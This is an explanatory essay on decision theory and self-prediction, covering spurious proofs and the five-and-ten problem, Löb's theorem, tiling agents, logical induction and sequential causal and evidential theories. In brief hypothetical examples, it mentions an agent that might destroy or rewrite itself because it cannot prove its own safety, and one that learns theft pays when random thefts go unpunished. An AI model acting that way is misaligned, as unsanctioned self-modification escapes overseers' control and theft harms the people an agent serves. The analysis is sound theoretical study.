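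The figure of 0.6 depends on how you revise your other beliefs. That calculation holds fixed the chance that someone who shoots has the lesion, but raises the chance that someone with the lesion shoots to 90 per cent. Joyce prefers to keep the chance of shooting at 70 per cent with the lesion and 10 per cent without it. Your probability of shooting must then stay between 0.1 and 0.7, and the acts tie at 0.4, so you end up leaning towards refraining rather than shooting. He admits he has no principled argument against the other method.

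Under both methods, Joyce says that once the two acts tie, you may do either. Anyone who shares Egan's judgement that you should refrain will find this uncomfortable. You will also regret whichever act you choose, since settling on it gives you new evidence against it. Joyce accepts this regret because no option in the problem avoids it.

The example poses a problem for Spohn's claim that the probabilities of present acts have no use. Your probability of shooting enters the formula indirectly, by changing your probability of having the lesion. Levi could keep the strong thesis by replying that this, too, is not a proper decision problem, but then someone who is holding a gun and has good statistics about people like her would get no advice on how to use those statistics.

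### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price argue that Levi and Joyce disagree less than they seem to. Joyce thinks that intending to do something partly consists in believing that one will do it, so the agent's probability for an act rises as her intention to do it grows. Ramsey thinks that an intention is a different kind of state from a belief, and that the agent must form the intention before she comes to believe that she will act. Both accept that a free agent need not match her decision to the evidence about what she usually does. Joyce calls this the evidential autonomy thesis and, as Ramsey did with his own view, restricts it to the act the agent is choosing now.

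In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) explain the special status of present acts with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally answer by considering the weather, without examining your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do now, you answer by considering what you should do. In Liu and Price's example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The guest answers the first question by making a decision and the second by making a prediction. If she had asked whether he expected to order toast today, she would only have been repeating the first question.

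Hájek complains that, on the strong thesis, an agent's probabilities for her own choices vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she stops, although she has learned nothing to justify either change. Liu and Price compare her to a detective who was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it, then found new evidence and is still thinking it over. Reporting her old figure would be misleading, and she has not yet reached a new one. One could still say that she has the old probability on record, or a forecast on a phone in her pocket, but the dispute would then be about what counts as her belief.

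This explains much of the disagreement, but a change of vocabulary does not settle a practical question raised by Murder Lesion. Between steps of deliberation, you have to decide whether your growing inclination to shoot should make you more worried about the lesion. Liu and Price note that Ramsey could allow a belief about an act once the agent has partly formed an intention to do it. If so, each step can produce new evidence for the next, whether or not the inclination itself is a belief.

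In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova defends a weaker claim, that deliberation complicates prediction. She adapts Marušić's marathon example and agrees with him that a runner should not treat the risk of giving up her training like the risk of losing the entry lottery, because only the first is up to her. Vavova's claim doesn't require the runner to ignore the evidence. For example, someone who knows that most attempts to give up smoking fail can find people to help and choose a better time to try.

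Vavova's version is broader than the others. She thinks that an agent who merely predicts her future self also ignores her own agency, and that this is a problem if the agent is deliberating about what that self will do. This applies to the buyer who chose correctly on 12 of 20 occasions if she is deciding today how to choose tomorrow. But she is also deciding whether to pay 5 to wait, and for that she needs to know how likely she is to do what she decides.

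### Beliefs that make themselves true

Vavova warns that a person who treats something under her control as if it were not may bring about her own failure, and so help make her forecast true. Joyce, following David Velleman, thinks beliefs about one's present decisions generally help make themselves true in this way. If believing that you will do something would make you do it, and believing that you won't would stop you, you will have good evidence for whichever belief you adopt. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom.

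Suppose the buyer will spend the evening preparing only if she is more than 80 per cent confident of choosing correctly tomorrow. If she prepares, she will certainly choose correctly, and if she doesn't, she will be right half the time. Two values of $q$, 1 and 1/2, are then accurate if she holds them. If $q$ is 1, waiting is worth 45 and she should wait. If $q$ is 1/2, waiting is worth 0 and she should buy now. Beliefs like these are called fixed points, because the facts they produce give her no reason to change them.

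She could not learn from experience which belief to hold. If she starts at 0.6 and waits a few times without preparing, her record will lower $q$ towards 1/2, but if she starts at 0.9, it will raise $q$ towards 1. In each case she learns the truth about a situation that her own belief helped to create. Murder Lesion has the opposite structure, since confidence in either act is a reason to do the other, so deliberation can settle only at a probability between the two extremes.

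Evidence can still help an observer predict which fixed point the buyer will reach. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever side lands face up is correct, but someone who knew the coin was biased could predict the result. Likewise, if the buyer has usually doubted herself, an observer should expect her to do so again. Her past doubts do not show that doubting herself is the better belief for her to adopt.

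A natural proposal is for the agent to find the beliefs that would be accurate if she held them (the fixed points) and adopt the one with the highest expected utility. For the buyer this is $q=1$, with a value of 45. Unlike ordinary wishful thinking, the rule allows only beliefs that would turn out to be true. It also avoids what Joyce calls the fallacy of reasoning "I am likely to do this, so I should", because the agent compares the results of the beliefs and doesn't treat her present forecast as a reason.

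However, she must already know what effects each belief would have, and she cannot change those effects by believing something different about them. Suppose there is only an even chance that preparing would help her. If she became confident and prepared, she would choose correctly with a probability of 0.75. That is below the 80 per cent confidence she needs to prepare, so the confident belief is no longer a fixed point. Yet if she were confident, waiting would still be worth 22.5 on average, much more than the 10 from buying now. The rule therefore excludes the belief that would serve her best, and if she drops the accuracy requirement to allow it, she is again engaging in wishful thinking.

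The rule also conflicts with conditionalisation, the ordinary way of learning from evidence. A buyer whose record has brought her to $q=1/2$ would have to jump to $q=1$ without any new evidence about how she chooses. She cannot do this if she changes her beliefs only by conditionalisation, even when she can see that the new belief would be accurate once she held it.

Joyce limits this freedom to present decisions, not acts that will result from future deliberation. The buyer's case is an exception only because her confidence today affects whether she prepares. If her confidence made no difference to tomorrow's choice, only one value of $q$ would be accurate, and she would have to find it from the evidence.

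## What goes wrong when an agent proves things about its own decisions

So far the buyer has drawn her value of $q$ from her plans, her preferences or her record. A computer program that can read its own source code and uses no randomness may be able to prove what it will do instead of estimating it, because its output follows from its code and its input. But an agent that can prove which act it will take now may lose the ability to compare that act with the others, and a theorem of logic limits an agent's ability to prove that its later acts will be good ones.

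### When the "if" is false

In formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. Suppose a program provably returns "buy now", and so provably doesn't return "wait". The axioms then prove that if it returns "wait", the buyer gains a million, and also that if it returns "wait", she loses a million. She can't use either result to value waiting. An agent that can prove which act it will take can therefore prove any value for the other acts, whereas for an agent that uses probabilities, certainty about its own act leaves those values undefined.

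Soares and Fallenstein describe a decision procedure that can go wrong in this way. It receives descriptions of an agent's program and of the environment, and considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries each policy in turn, looking for a proof that if the program returns that policy, the environment produces that outcome. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The procedure recommends the first policy for which it finds a proof. In the blackmail case, it starts with the outcome of losing nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads to that outcome, but it finds one for refusing, because the researcher's prediction depends on the same program, so it recommends refusing.

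Now suppose the program always returns Low, in an environment where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

The procedure cannot make this mistake when it evaluates its own program. If it picked a policy because the axioms proved that it would never return that policy, it would return the policy, and the axioms would have proved something false. But the procedure needs unlimited power to tell whether a proof exists. It also needs a proof that some policy leads to a good outcome, and there may be none if the environment involves chance or contains other agents searching for proofs about the procedure.

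### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Demski and Garrabrant use a simpler agent to show how a proof about oneself can cause a bad choice. The agent can take five dollars or ten, and cares only about money. Its program has three lines:

1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of any sentence of the form "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns $x$, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10.
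2. If the search finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

The universe is another program, which returns whatever the agent returns. Each program can refer to the other's code. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five dollars. This is surprising because taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10, so one would expect the search to find no proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, and the agent to take the ten.

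The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to any formal system that contains enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. With $\Box$ standing for "it is provable that", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, even a reliable system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only if it can prove the sentence S itself.

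To apply the theorem, let P be the sentence "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. A long enough search will find a proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will return 5.
2. The universe will then return 5 as well, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent will not return 10, so the second half of P has a false "if" and is also true.
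4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, because steps 1 to 3 use only the code of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every sentence in it is true, including the one about what happens if the agent takes 10, which is true because the agent never takes 10. Searching longer doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

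A program that chose for the buyer could fail in the same way. Suppose it waits by default, but buys now if it proves that the buyer gets 10 if it buys now and 0 if it waits. If it finds such a proof, it doesn't wait, so the claim about waiting is true simply because its condition is false. The program buys now, and the buyer ends up with 35 less than if the program had waited and chosen correctly.

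A proof can only ever lead the agent in this example to take 5, which may make the example look contrived. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both acts lead to, shortest proofs first, and takes the act that the proof shows to be better. In the simple universe it takes 10, because the ordinary proof that 10 leads to 10 is very short. Replacing the universe with a more complicated program that gives the same results makes the ordinary proof longer. The spurious proof hardly changes, because it makes little use of how the universe works. Once the spurious proof is shorter, the agent finds it first and takes 5.

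### Logical counterfactuals

These agents lack a logical counterfactual, an account of what would happen if an algorithm returned something it provably doesn't return. Causal decision theory doesn't supply one, because it holds fixed everything the agent's physical act doesn't cause. When two identical programs each decide whether to cooperate, the theory therefore includes cases in which one cooperates and the other defects, although they are logically impossible.

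Soares and Fallenstein's remedy, changing the algorithm's output everywhere it runs, is easy to state for exact copies and much harder to state for anything else. The copy in their game could be replaced with an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80 per cent of the time. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The expected value of cooperating is then 1.6, and that of defecting is 1.4. To calculate these figures, the agent has to know how its output is related to the opponent's. But the opponent's program may be written in another programming language or use only a rough model of the agent, and Soares and Fallenstein know of no satisfactory general method for finding such connections.

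They also ask which laws of logic fail when one supposes that a deterministic program returns something other than what it actually returns, and how that failure affects other logical statements. They are not sure these questions are meaningful. It is also unclear which things have alternatives. They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and if it isn't, how complex a procedure must be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose High.

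The right counterfactual in the five-and-ten problem seems obvious to an outsider. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an outsider can replace the agent with one that takes 10 and see what the new agent gets. The outsider has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. The agent cannot observe this division and sees only the one act it takes.

People make such choices without a theory. Someone who knows she will take the ten dollars may think she would have to be blind to take the five. Her prediction is absurd but harmless, because it is about the worse act. The formal agent makes an absurd prediction about the better act, and so never takes it.

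### Random acts and rules about proofs

According to Demski and Garrabrant, the problem often remains even when an agent is slightly uncertain what it will do, as any real agent arguably must be. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for the case where it does. Uncertainty can also make the counterfactual well defined but unreasonable. In one of their examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged agent to do other harmful things too, so going right looks terrible. If this is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the path on the right. The buyer who thought that only an impulsive person would wait made the same mistake.

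Occasionally forcing the agent to take each act works better, because the agent sees real results. Kim and Lee used this remedy for Self-AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to foresee its random acts, or it may treat them as a special case and ignore what it learns from them. One way to keep these acts unpredictable is to make the agent take a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

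Even then, a random act may have different results from the same act done on purpose. In another of their examples, an agent that sometimes acts at random applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's code and wants someone who would not steal. He may not foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing something unlikely to recur, so the agent learns that theft is profitable. But if it stole by policy, the interviewer would notice and not hire it.

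In the comments on a 2018 online version of *Embedded Agency*, the user Gurkenglas proposed giving each act at least an infinitesimal probability $\varepsilon$, smaller than any positive real number. Acts with this probability never happen, but assigning it keeps the calculation from dividing by zero. It also prevents the spurious proof in the original problem from being self-fulfilling. That proof predicts that an agent taking 10 with probability $\varepsilon$ will get $5(1-\varepsilon)+0\varepsilon=5-5\varepsilon$. The agent would in fact get $5(1-\varepsilon)+10\varepsilon=5+5\varepsilon$, so the prediction is false.

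Garrabrant replied with a case in which the agent has a twin running the same code, and both get nothing if their choices differ. The agent can prove that the twin does whatever the agent does, which makes taking 10 the better act. By Löb's theorem it can also prove that the twin takes 5, which makes taking 10 worthless. If the agent falls back on taking 5 when its proofs conflict, both take 5 and the second proof is correct. Gurkenglas answered that the twin has its own infinitesimal chance of acting differently, so the agent can prove neither claim. Garrabrant also objected, more generally, that the repair assumes a source of randomness whose results affect only the agent's act. That assumption already separates the agent from its surroundings, and in effect builds in the counterfactuals of causal decision theory.

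Another repair restricts what the agent can prove about itself. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it will take some act takes a different one. If its axioms are sound, it can therefore never prove what it will do, so it never gets the provably false "if" clause that a spurious proof needs. Garrabrant said that an agent with this rule will eventually prove that taking 5 yields 5 and that taking 10 yields 10. But the rule was designed for agents that draw every consequence of what they have proved. A more haphazard search might prove "I take 5, and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take 5", which would make the spurious proof possible again.

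The chicken rule builds Levi's requirement into a program, because it prevents the agent from ruling out any of its present options with certainty. The rule wouldn't help with tomorrow's choice, which the agent needs to predict.

### Why an agent cannot prove that its later self is sound

Suppose the buyer is a program that buys only if it has proved that buying is profitable. Tomorrow it will receive a report that takes a long proof to analyse. If the program could show today that it will buy tomorrow only if buying is profitable, it would be justified in relying on tomorrow's purchases without working through every possible report.

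The program can prove that if it buys tomorrow, its axioms prove that buying is profitable. To conclude that buying will then be profitable, it needs the principle that whatever its axioms prove about profit is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this principle for a particular offer only if it can already prove that the offer is profitable. If it instead added the principle as a new axiom covering everything the enlarged set of axioms can prove, Löb's theorem would make every sentence provable, including that a ruinous offer is profitable. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. It applies equally to a successor that the agent builds with the same axioms.

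Checking each later act in advance would avoid the obstacle, but it would also remove the reason for having a later self that knows more. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they trusted it because they knew how it searched for good ones. Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant note that a driver plans a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step, and trusts herself to handle the details.

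This problem is hard to see in the standard theory because the theory assumes that agents know every logical truth. If such an agent learns that its later self will be rational, it can work out exactly what that self will do, as backward induction requires. But an agent with limited time has to judge its later reasoning without working through it.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes three problems this lack of trust can cause. An agent that proves a difficult result and writes it in a notebook may be unable to use it a week later, because it can infer from the note that the result was provable, but not that it is true. An agent that sees an exact copy of itself make the same decision it faces cannot save time by copying the choice. And an agent that must prove it will always be safe may want to destroy or rewrite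 itself, because it cannot prove that it will be safe if it carries on.

### Weaker axioms and the procrastination paradox

One way around the obstacle is to give each later self weaker axioms. Level 0 is Peano arithmetic. Level 1 adds the axiom that everything provable at level 0 is true, level 2 adds the same axiom about level 1, and so on. An agent at level 10 can trust everything that a successor at level 9 proves, and can rely on any act for which the successor requires a proof. But each self can prove less than the one before it, and the self at level 0 cannot trust any successor with axioms as strong as its own.

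An endless chain would not run out, but it leads to the procrastination paradox. An agent has to make sure that a button gets pressed, and it doesn't matter when. At each step, it leaves the button to its next self if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. The first self reasons that the second will act only on a proof that the button will get pressed, then or later. The first self trusts such proofs, so it leaves the button alone. Every later self reasons the same way about the one after it, so each has a justification for leaving the button and none ever presses it.

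With a deadline, the same reasoning is harmless. The last self can meet the goal only by pressing the button, so it presses, and all the earlier selves were right to wait. Without a deadline, each self's confidence depends on the next self's, and nothing else justifies it. No real agent has infinitely many steps ahead of it, but the paradox shows that a method of self-trust can produce false beliefs about later acts even when every inference follows the rules.

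*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that explains what goes wrong. If every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next is sound, the theories have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" greater than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. The theories may be consistent, but they cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers. Such a theory can prove that the agent presses the button at some numbered step, although the agent presses it at none of the ordinary ones.

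The buyer's $q$ corresponds here to the chance that a later self will press the button, and the agent sets it to 1 without good grounds. Suppose each self values a press at 100 if it presses the button itself and at 101 if a later self does. With $q=1$, no self ever presses the button, and they all get 0. A self that estimated $q$ would press the button unless its estimate was above about 0.99, and a long record of earlier selves not pressing would be evidence against so high a figure.

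The workshop report compares three designs that get past the Löbian obstacle. A "waterfall" is an endless chain of theories like the one in the theorem.

| Design | Avoids endless delay | Can imitate a copy facing the same decision | Can trust itself without rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's waterfall | No | No | No |
| Consistency waterfall, a modified version | Yes | No | No |
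| Model polymorphism | Yes | No | Yes |

Model polymorphism does best because it lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself about future decisions. This trust doesn't extend to the decision the agent faces now, so the agent still can't imitate a copy. One reader of the report thought this limit was a merit, because if an agent did whatever it learned its copy would do, someone could get it to do anything by telling it what it was about to do. The report now specifies that the copy must have reached its decision independently.

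*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a simpler condition for a program in a game that may hand over to a successor. Program X accepts program Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, because it can't lose sooner than it does. The safety argument is by induction. X can't lose in one step, so if Peano arithmetic is sound, neither can Y. Handing over to Y takes a step, so X can't lose in two steps, then neither can Y, and so on. This guarantees that no successor loses, even though X can't predict what its successors will do. But this kind of condition suits goals of avoiding something. It wouldn't make an agent press the button, because an agent that never presses it hasn't lost at any particular step.

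Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of this programme in a general-purpose system for checking proofs. A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* described their work as the first such system that could reason about programs that check proofs about other proof-checking programs, to any depth. The depth depends on assuming that certain very large infinite numbers exist, which standard set theory can't prove. The main evidence was a working prototype, which the reviewer noted was itself harder to verify. The result concerns what an agent can believe about later proofs and leaves open how the agent should choose between acts.

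Nik Weaver's proposal for the notebook problem lets the agent act on a sentence without necessarily believing it. The agent is willing to act if it has proved the sentence, or proved that it is provable, or proved that it is provably provable, and so on. It can then use its notes, but it still can't rely on a later self, because it can't tell in advance how many layers of "provable" that self's conclusions will need. *Working through a small tiling result*, a forum post from May 2025, similarly has the agent prove that there will be a proof of safety instead of proving safety itself. Concluding that the agent is in fact safe still requires assuming that its axioms are sound.

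### Probabilities instead of proofs

According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest repairs based on proof are inconsistent, and weaker ones can lead to endless delay. An agent that uses probabilities can hold a high degree of trust without a proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that it can also have almost complete knowledge of its own probabilities. Whenever its probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent can be certain of this.

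The word "strictly" prevents a contradiction. Consider the sentence G, "the agent's probability for G is below 1/2". If the probability were below 1/2, the agent would be certain that it was, and so certain of G. If it were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that G was false. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, and the agent can't be certain on which side of 1/2 it lies. (Reflective oracles avoid contradiction in much the same way.)

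This gives an agent accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and those of a later self with the same probabilities, but it doesn't ensure that the later self will act well. According to the workshop report, the approach is subject to a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox, and its author didn't know whether it overcomes the Löbian obstacle.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) goes further, describing an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before it can prove or refute them. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. Imagined traders, each following a rule that a computer can run quickly, look for mistakes in the prices. Each day the algorithm sets prices that keep any trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices were repeatedly too low for some recognisable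 kind of sentence, a trader could exploit the pattern, so the algorithm has to correct it.

Trust in later beliefs follows from the same condition. In the long run, the agent's current probability for a sentence roughly equals the probability it expects, on average, to assign later. If the agent supposes that its later probability will be above some figure, its current probability given that supposition is at least roughly that figure. The agent doesn't need to know what it will have proved by then. However, the condition doesn't set a date by which either result must hold.

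Suppose the buyer needs a long calculation to find out whether she is in the good case, and expects her probability for it tomorrow to be either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances. Her probability today should then be about 0.6, which makes buying now worth 28. If she waits and acts on her later belief, she will buy at 0.9, where buying is worth 82, and decline at 0.3, where it is worth −26. After the cost of 5, waiting is worth 36, so she should wait. But if she expects to choose at random tomorrow, waiting is worth only 9 and she should buy now. Logical induction supports her trust in tomorrow's probabilities either way, but it doesn't tell her how she will act on them, so she also needs a belief about her later decision rule.

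Logical induction also doesn't supply the missing counterfactuals. A logical inductor can value an act by dividing the price of "I take the ten dollars and get ten" by the price of "I take the ten dollars". If the agent never takes the ten dollars, both prices fall towards zero and their ratio can stay badly wrong, because no trader can make much money by correcting it. Occasional random acts would correct the ratio, but they bring back the security guard problem. Wyeth's theorem about self-trust broke down at a similar point.

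## How the world responds to what it expects the agent to do

Until now the seller has reacted, at most, to the fact that the buyer waits. He may also react to how well he expects her to choose afterwards. Suppose he withdraws the offer from a buyer who waits with probability $r$, so that she gets nothing for her 5. Otherwise she chooses as before. Waiting is then worth

$$(1-r)(90q-40)-5$$

If $r$ is the same for every buyer, better judgement can only help a buyer, and one with $q=1$ should wait if $r$ is below 0.7. But a discerning buyer accepts only in the good case, when the seller may be charging too little, so the seller would rather deal with someone less careful. Suppose the seller can judge how discerning each buyer is and sets $r=0.8q$.

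| $q$ | Value of waiting if he never withdraws | Chance that he withdraws | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 0.48 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 0.56 | 5.1 |
| 0.85 | 31.5 | 0.68 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 45 | 0.8 | 5 |

Waiting is never worth more than about 6.7, and buying now is worth 10, so she should always buy now. Above $q=0.85$, becoming more reliable makes waiting worse, because she loses more from withdrawn offers than she gains from choosing better.

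The harm comes from the seller's forecast, not from the buyer's accuracy. If he thinks a perfectly discerning buyer chooses by tossing a coin, $r$ is 0.4 and waiting is worth 25 to her. If he thinks a buyer who chooses correctly only 60 per cent of the time is never wrong, $r$ is 0.8 and she expects to lose 2.2 by waiting. The buyer therefore needs a belief about the seller's forecast as well as her own, and about how the two are connected. For example, if she plans to be more careful tomorrow, she has to decide whether to expect him to have foreseen it.

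### Three values for a sequence of acts

The answer depends on whether the buyer treats her own acts as evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out what the two theories recommend when an agent acts more than once. The environment has a hidden state $s$, which contains information about the agent that the agent lacks, such as what the seller has concluded about the buyer. The hidden state can influence both what the agent does and what it observes. The agent's model $\mu$ gives probabilities for the hidden state, the agent's own acts and its percepts.

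After a history $h$, the value of taking the act $a$ and then following the policy $\pi$ is

$$V(h,a)=\sum_e P(e)\,\big(u(e)+V(h,a,e)\big)$$

Here $u(e)$ is the utility of the next percept, and $V(h,a,e)$ is the value of carrying on with $\pi$ after it. The theories differ over the probability $P(e)$:

- The action-evidential value uses $\mu(e\mid h,a)$, the probability of the percept given the next act.
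- The policy-evidential value uses $\mu(e\mid h,a,\pi)$, which also takes as given that the agent will follow $\pi$ for the rest of its life.
- The causal value uses $\mu(e\mid h,\text{do}(a))$. The notation $\text{do}(a)$ means setting the act from outside, which cuts its connection to whatever would normally have influenced it.

In effect, the agent assigns the hidden state probability $\mu(s\mid h,a)$ under the first, $\mu(s\mid h,\pi)$ under the second and $\mu(s\mid h)$ under the third. Even a causal agent learns about the hidden state from its past acts, but not from the act it is considering.

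Invented figures show how the three can disagree about the buyer. Four buyers in five are discerning and choose correctly 99 per cent of the time after waiting. The others are right half the time. The seller knows which kind each buyer is, but the buyers don't. The seller withdraws the offer from 80 per cent of the discerning buyers who wait, and from none of the others. Discerning buyers wait 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. The buyer is considering a policy of waiting and then buying only in the good case.

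| How she values waiting | Probability that she is discerning | Probability that he withdraws | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.80 | 0.64 | 13 |
| Action-evidential | 0.86 | 0.69 | 10.7 |
| Policy-evidential | 0.92 | 0.74 | 8 |

She should wait according to the first two values, but buy now for 10 according to the third. Waiting is evidence that she is discerning, because discerning buyers wait more often. Planning to choose correctly is also evidence that she is discerning, and under the policy-evidential value this evidence counts against waiting even before she has done anything.

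The causal value is the same whether the agent's next act is set from outside alone or together with all its later acts. Later acts are evidence about the hidden state only because they are more likely in some hidden states than in others. Setting them from outside removes that connection, and a later act cannot cause an earlier percept. In the formula, fixing the later acts too only brings in the probabilities of the later percepts, which add up to one. Everitt and colleagues prove that the next percept therefore always has the same probability under both interventions.

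The paper's own illustration of the evidential split is less convincing. A parasite makes people ill and also fond of cats. An agent can pay 4 for a cure or risk an illness valued at −10. If it skips the cure, it may meet a kitten it could pet. In the paper's calculation, an action-evidential agent values skipping the cure at −4.3, so it pays. A policy-evidential agent takes its plan not to pet the kitten as a sign of health, values skipping the cure at −3.5, and doesn't pay. But when no kitten appears, the model has the agent make a meaningless second choice at even odds, and treats a choice that matches the plan as further evidence of health. Without this second choice, the policy-evidential agent would value skipping the cure at about −5.1, and both agents would pay.

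The framework also contains two self-predictions. The model $\mu$ gives every act a nonzero probability in every hidden state, because the agent could not condition on an act it thought impossible. The agent uses these probabilities to learn about the hidden state. But when it calculates the value of a policy, it assumes it will follow the policy exactly. Everitt and colleagues justify this by allowing only time-consistent policies, in which each later act will look best when the time comes. This is backward induction, and it sets $q=1$. The buyer in the table thinks she may be someone who is right only half the time, yet she values waiting as if she could not make a mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between the model and the policy, and say they are interested in planning problems rather than problems caused by a poor model.

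### Looking into Newcomb's box

In Everitt and colleagues' sequential version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can look into the opaque box before it chooses. Looking is free and doesn't change what is inside. The box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. There are six policies, with these values in dollars:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
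|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

If an action-evidential agent looks in the box, it knows what is inside before it chooses. Its choice then gives it no further evidence about the contents, so looking and taking one box is worth only the average of nothing and a million. If it doesn't look, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full.

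A policy-evidential agent values the policy of taking one box equally highly whether or not it looks, because always taking one box is a sign of a full box. But it wouldn't follow that policy after looking. Once it has seen a million dollars in the box, it values taking one box at 1,000,000 and taking both at 1,001,000, so it would take both. Only the policy of not looking is time-consistent, and both evidential agents choose it. A causal agent takes both boxes either way and doesn't care whether it looks.

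Both evidential agents would pay to avoid this free information. If the action-evidential agent looked, it would take both boxes, which it values at 501,000, so it would pay up to 489,000 not to look. The policy-evidential agent would pay up to 979,000. Both conditionalise and then take the best act, as Good's theorem requires. But Good's proof also requires each hypothesis to have the same probability whichever act the agent takes, which isn't true for the evidential agents here.

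In another version, the agent can pay 300,000 for a contract that fines it 2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction. It will then take one box, the predictor will foresee this, and the agent will get 700,000 instead of the 501,000 it would otherwise expect. The evidential agents refuse because they expect to take one box without a contract.

Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much its followers end up with. The causal theory does badly by this test in Newcomb's problem, and the evidential theories do badly in the parasite problem, because refusing to pet a kitten doesn't cure an infection. They conclude that none of the three theories is the final answer.

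They also show that the causal value depends on a choice the modeller makes. The modeller can always remove the hidden state and treat its effects as chance, without changing the probability of any sequence of acts and percepts. The two evidential values stay the same, but the causal agent now makes the same choices as the action-evidential one. For the buyer, the causal value of waiting would fall from 13 to 10.7, although nothing she could observe had changed. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

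### Models that an agent has to learn

All these calculations take the model as given, and Everitt and colleagues assume it is accurate. Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the theory of learning agents, thinks decision theorists are wrong to start from a given model. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she objects that realistic agents must learn everything they know. In her view, a kind of model makes sense only together with a method for learning models of that kind, so decision theorists cannot settle how an agent should decide and leave learning for later.

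Her main case is a repeated Newcomb's problem. A simple learning agent tracks the average payoff of each act. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the average approaches 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, so the agent learns to take one. It does this even though its method of trying acts and keeping the ones that pay looks like causal decision theory. The agent comes to believe that taking one box makes the money appear, so the causes in its learned model are not physical causes.

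The argument holds only under some conditions. An agent that learns by trial and error must sometimes try the act it thinks is worse. If the predictor can foresee the agent's policy but not its random trials, then while the agent usually takes one box, randomly trying both will earn it an extra thousand. The agent might then never settle on one box. This is the problem of the security guard whose random thefts went unpunished.

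A causal theorist can also accept the result without changing her mind about the original problem. If the predictor learns from past choices, taking one box today makes it more likely to fill the box next time, which is an ordinary causal reason to take one box. Kosoy agrees that an agent facing such a predictor would learn to take one box in this way. She adds that if a weak predictor looked only at the agent's code and ignored its choices, the agent would learn to take both boxes.

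Abram Demski, in the same discussion, agreed that decision theory should not be separated from learning, but asked what would happen if the agent met the predictor only rarely. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, and the agent discounts money at the next meeting by a factor $\delta$. Taking both boxes gains it 1,000 now and costs it $1{,}000{,}000\,\delta$ later, so it takes both if $\delta$ is below 0.001. Kosoy replied that such an agent prefers a small gain now to a large one later, and gets what it prefers. Demski objected that if the predictor had studied the agent's code before the first meeting, an agent that reliably takes one box would have been richer from the start, so impatience does not explain the loss. He also pointed out that an agent has no later gains to protect at the last meeting, and if it knows which meeting is the last, the reason for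 taking one box at the earlier meetings can disappear too.

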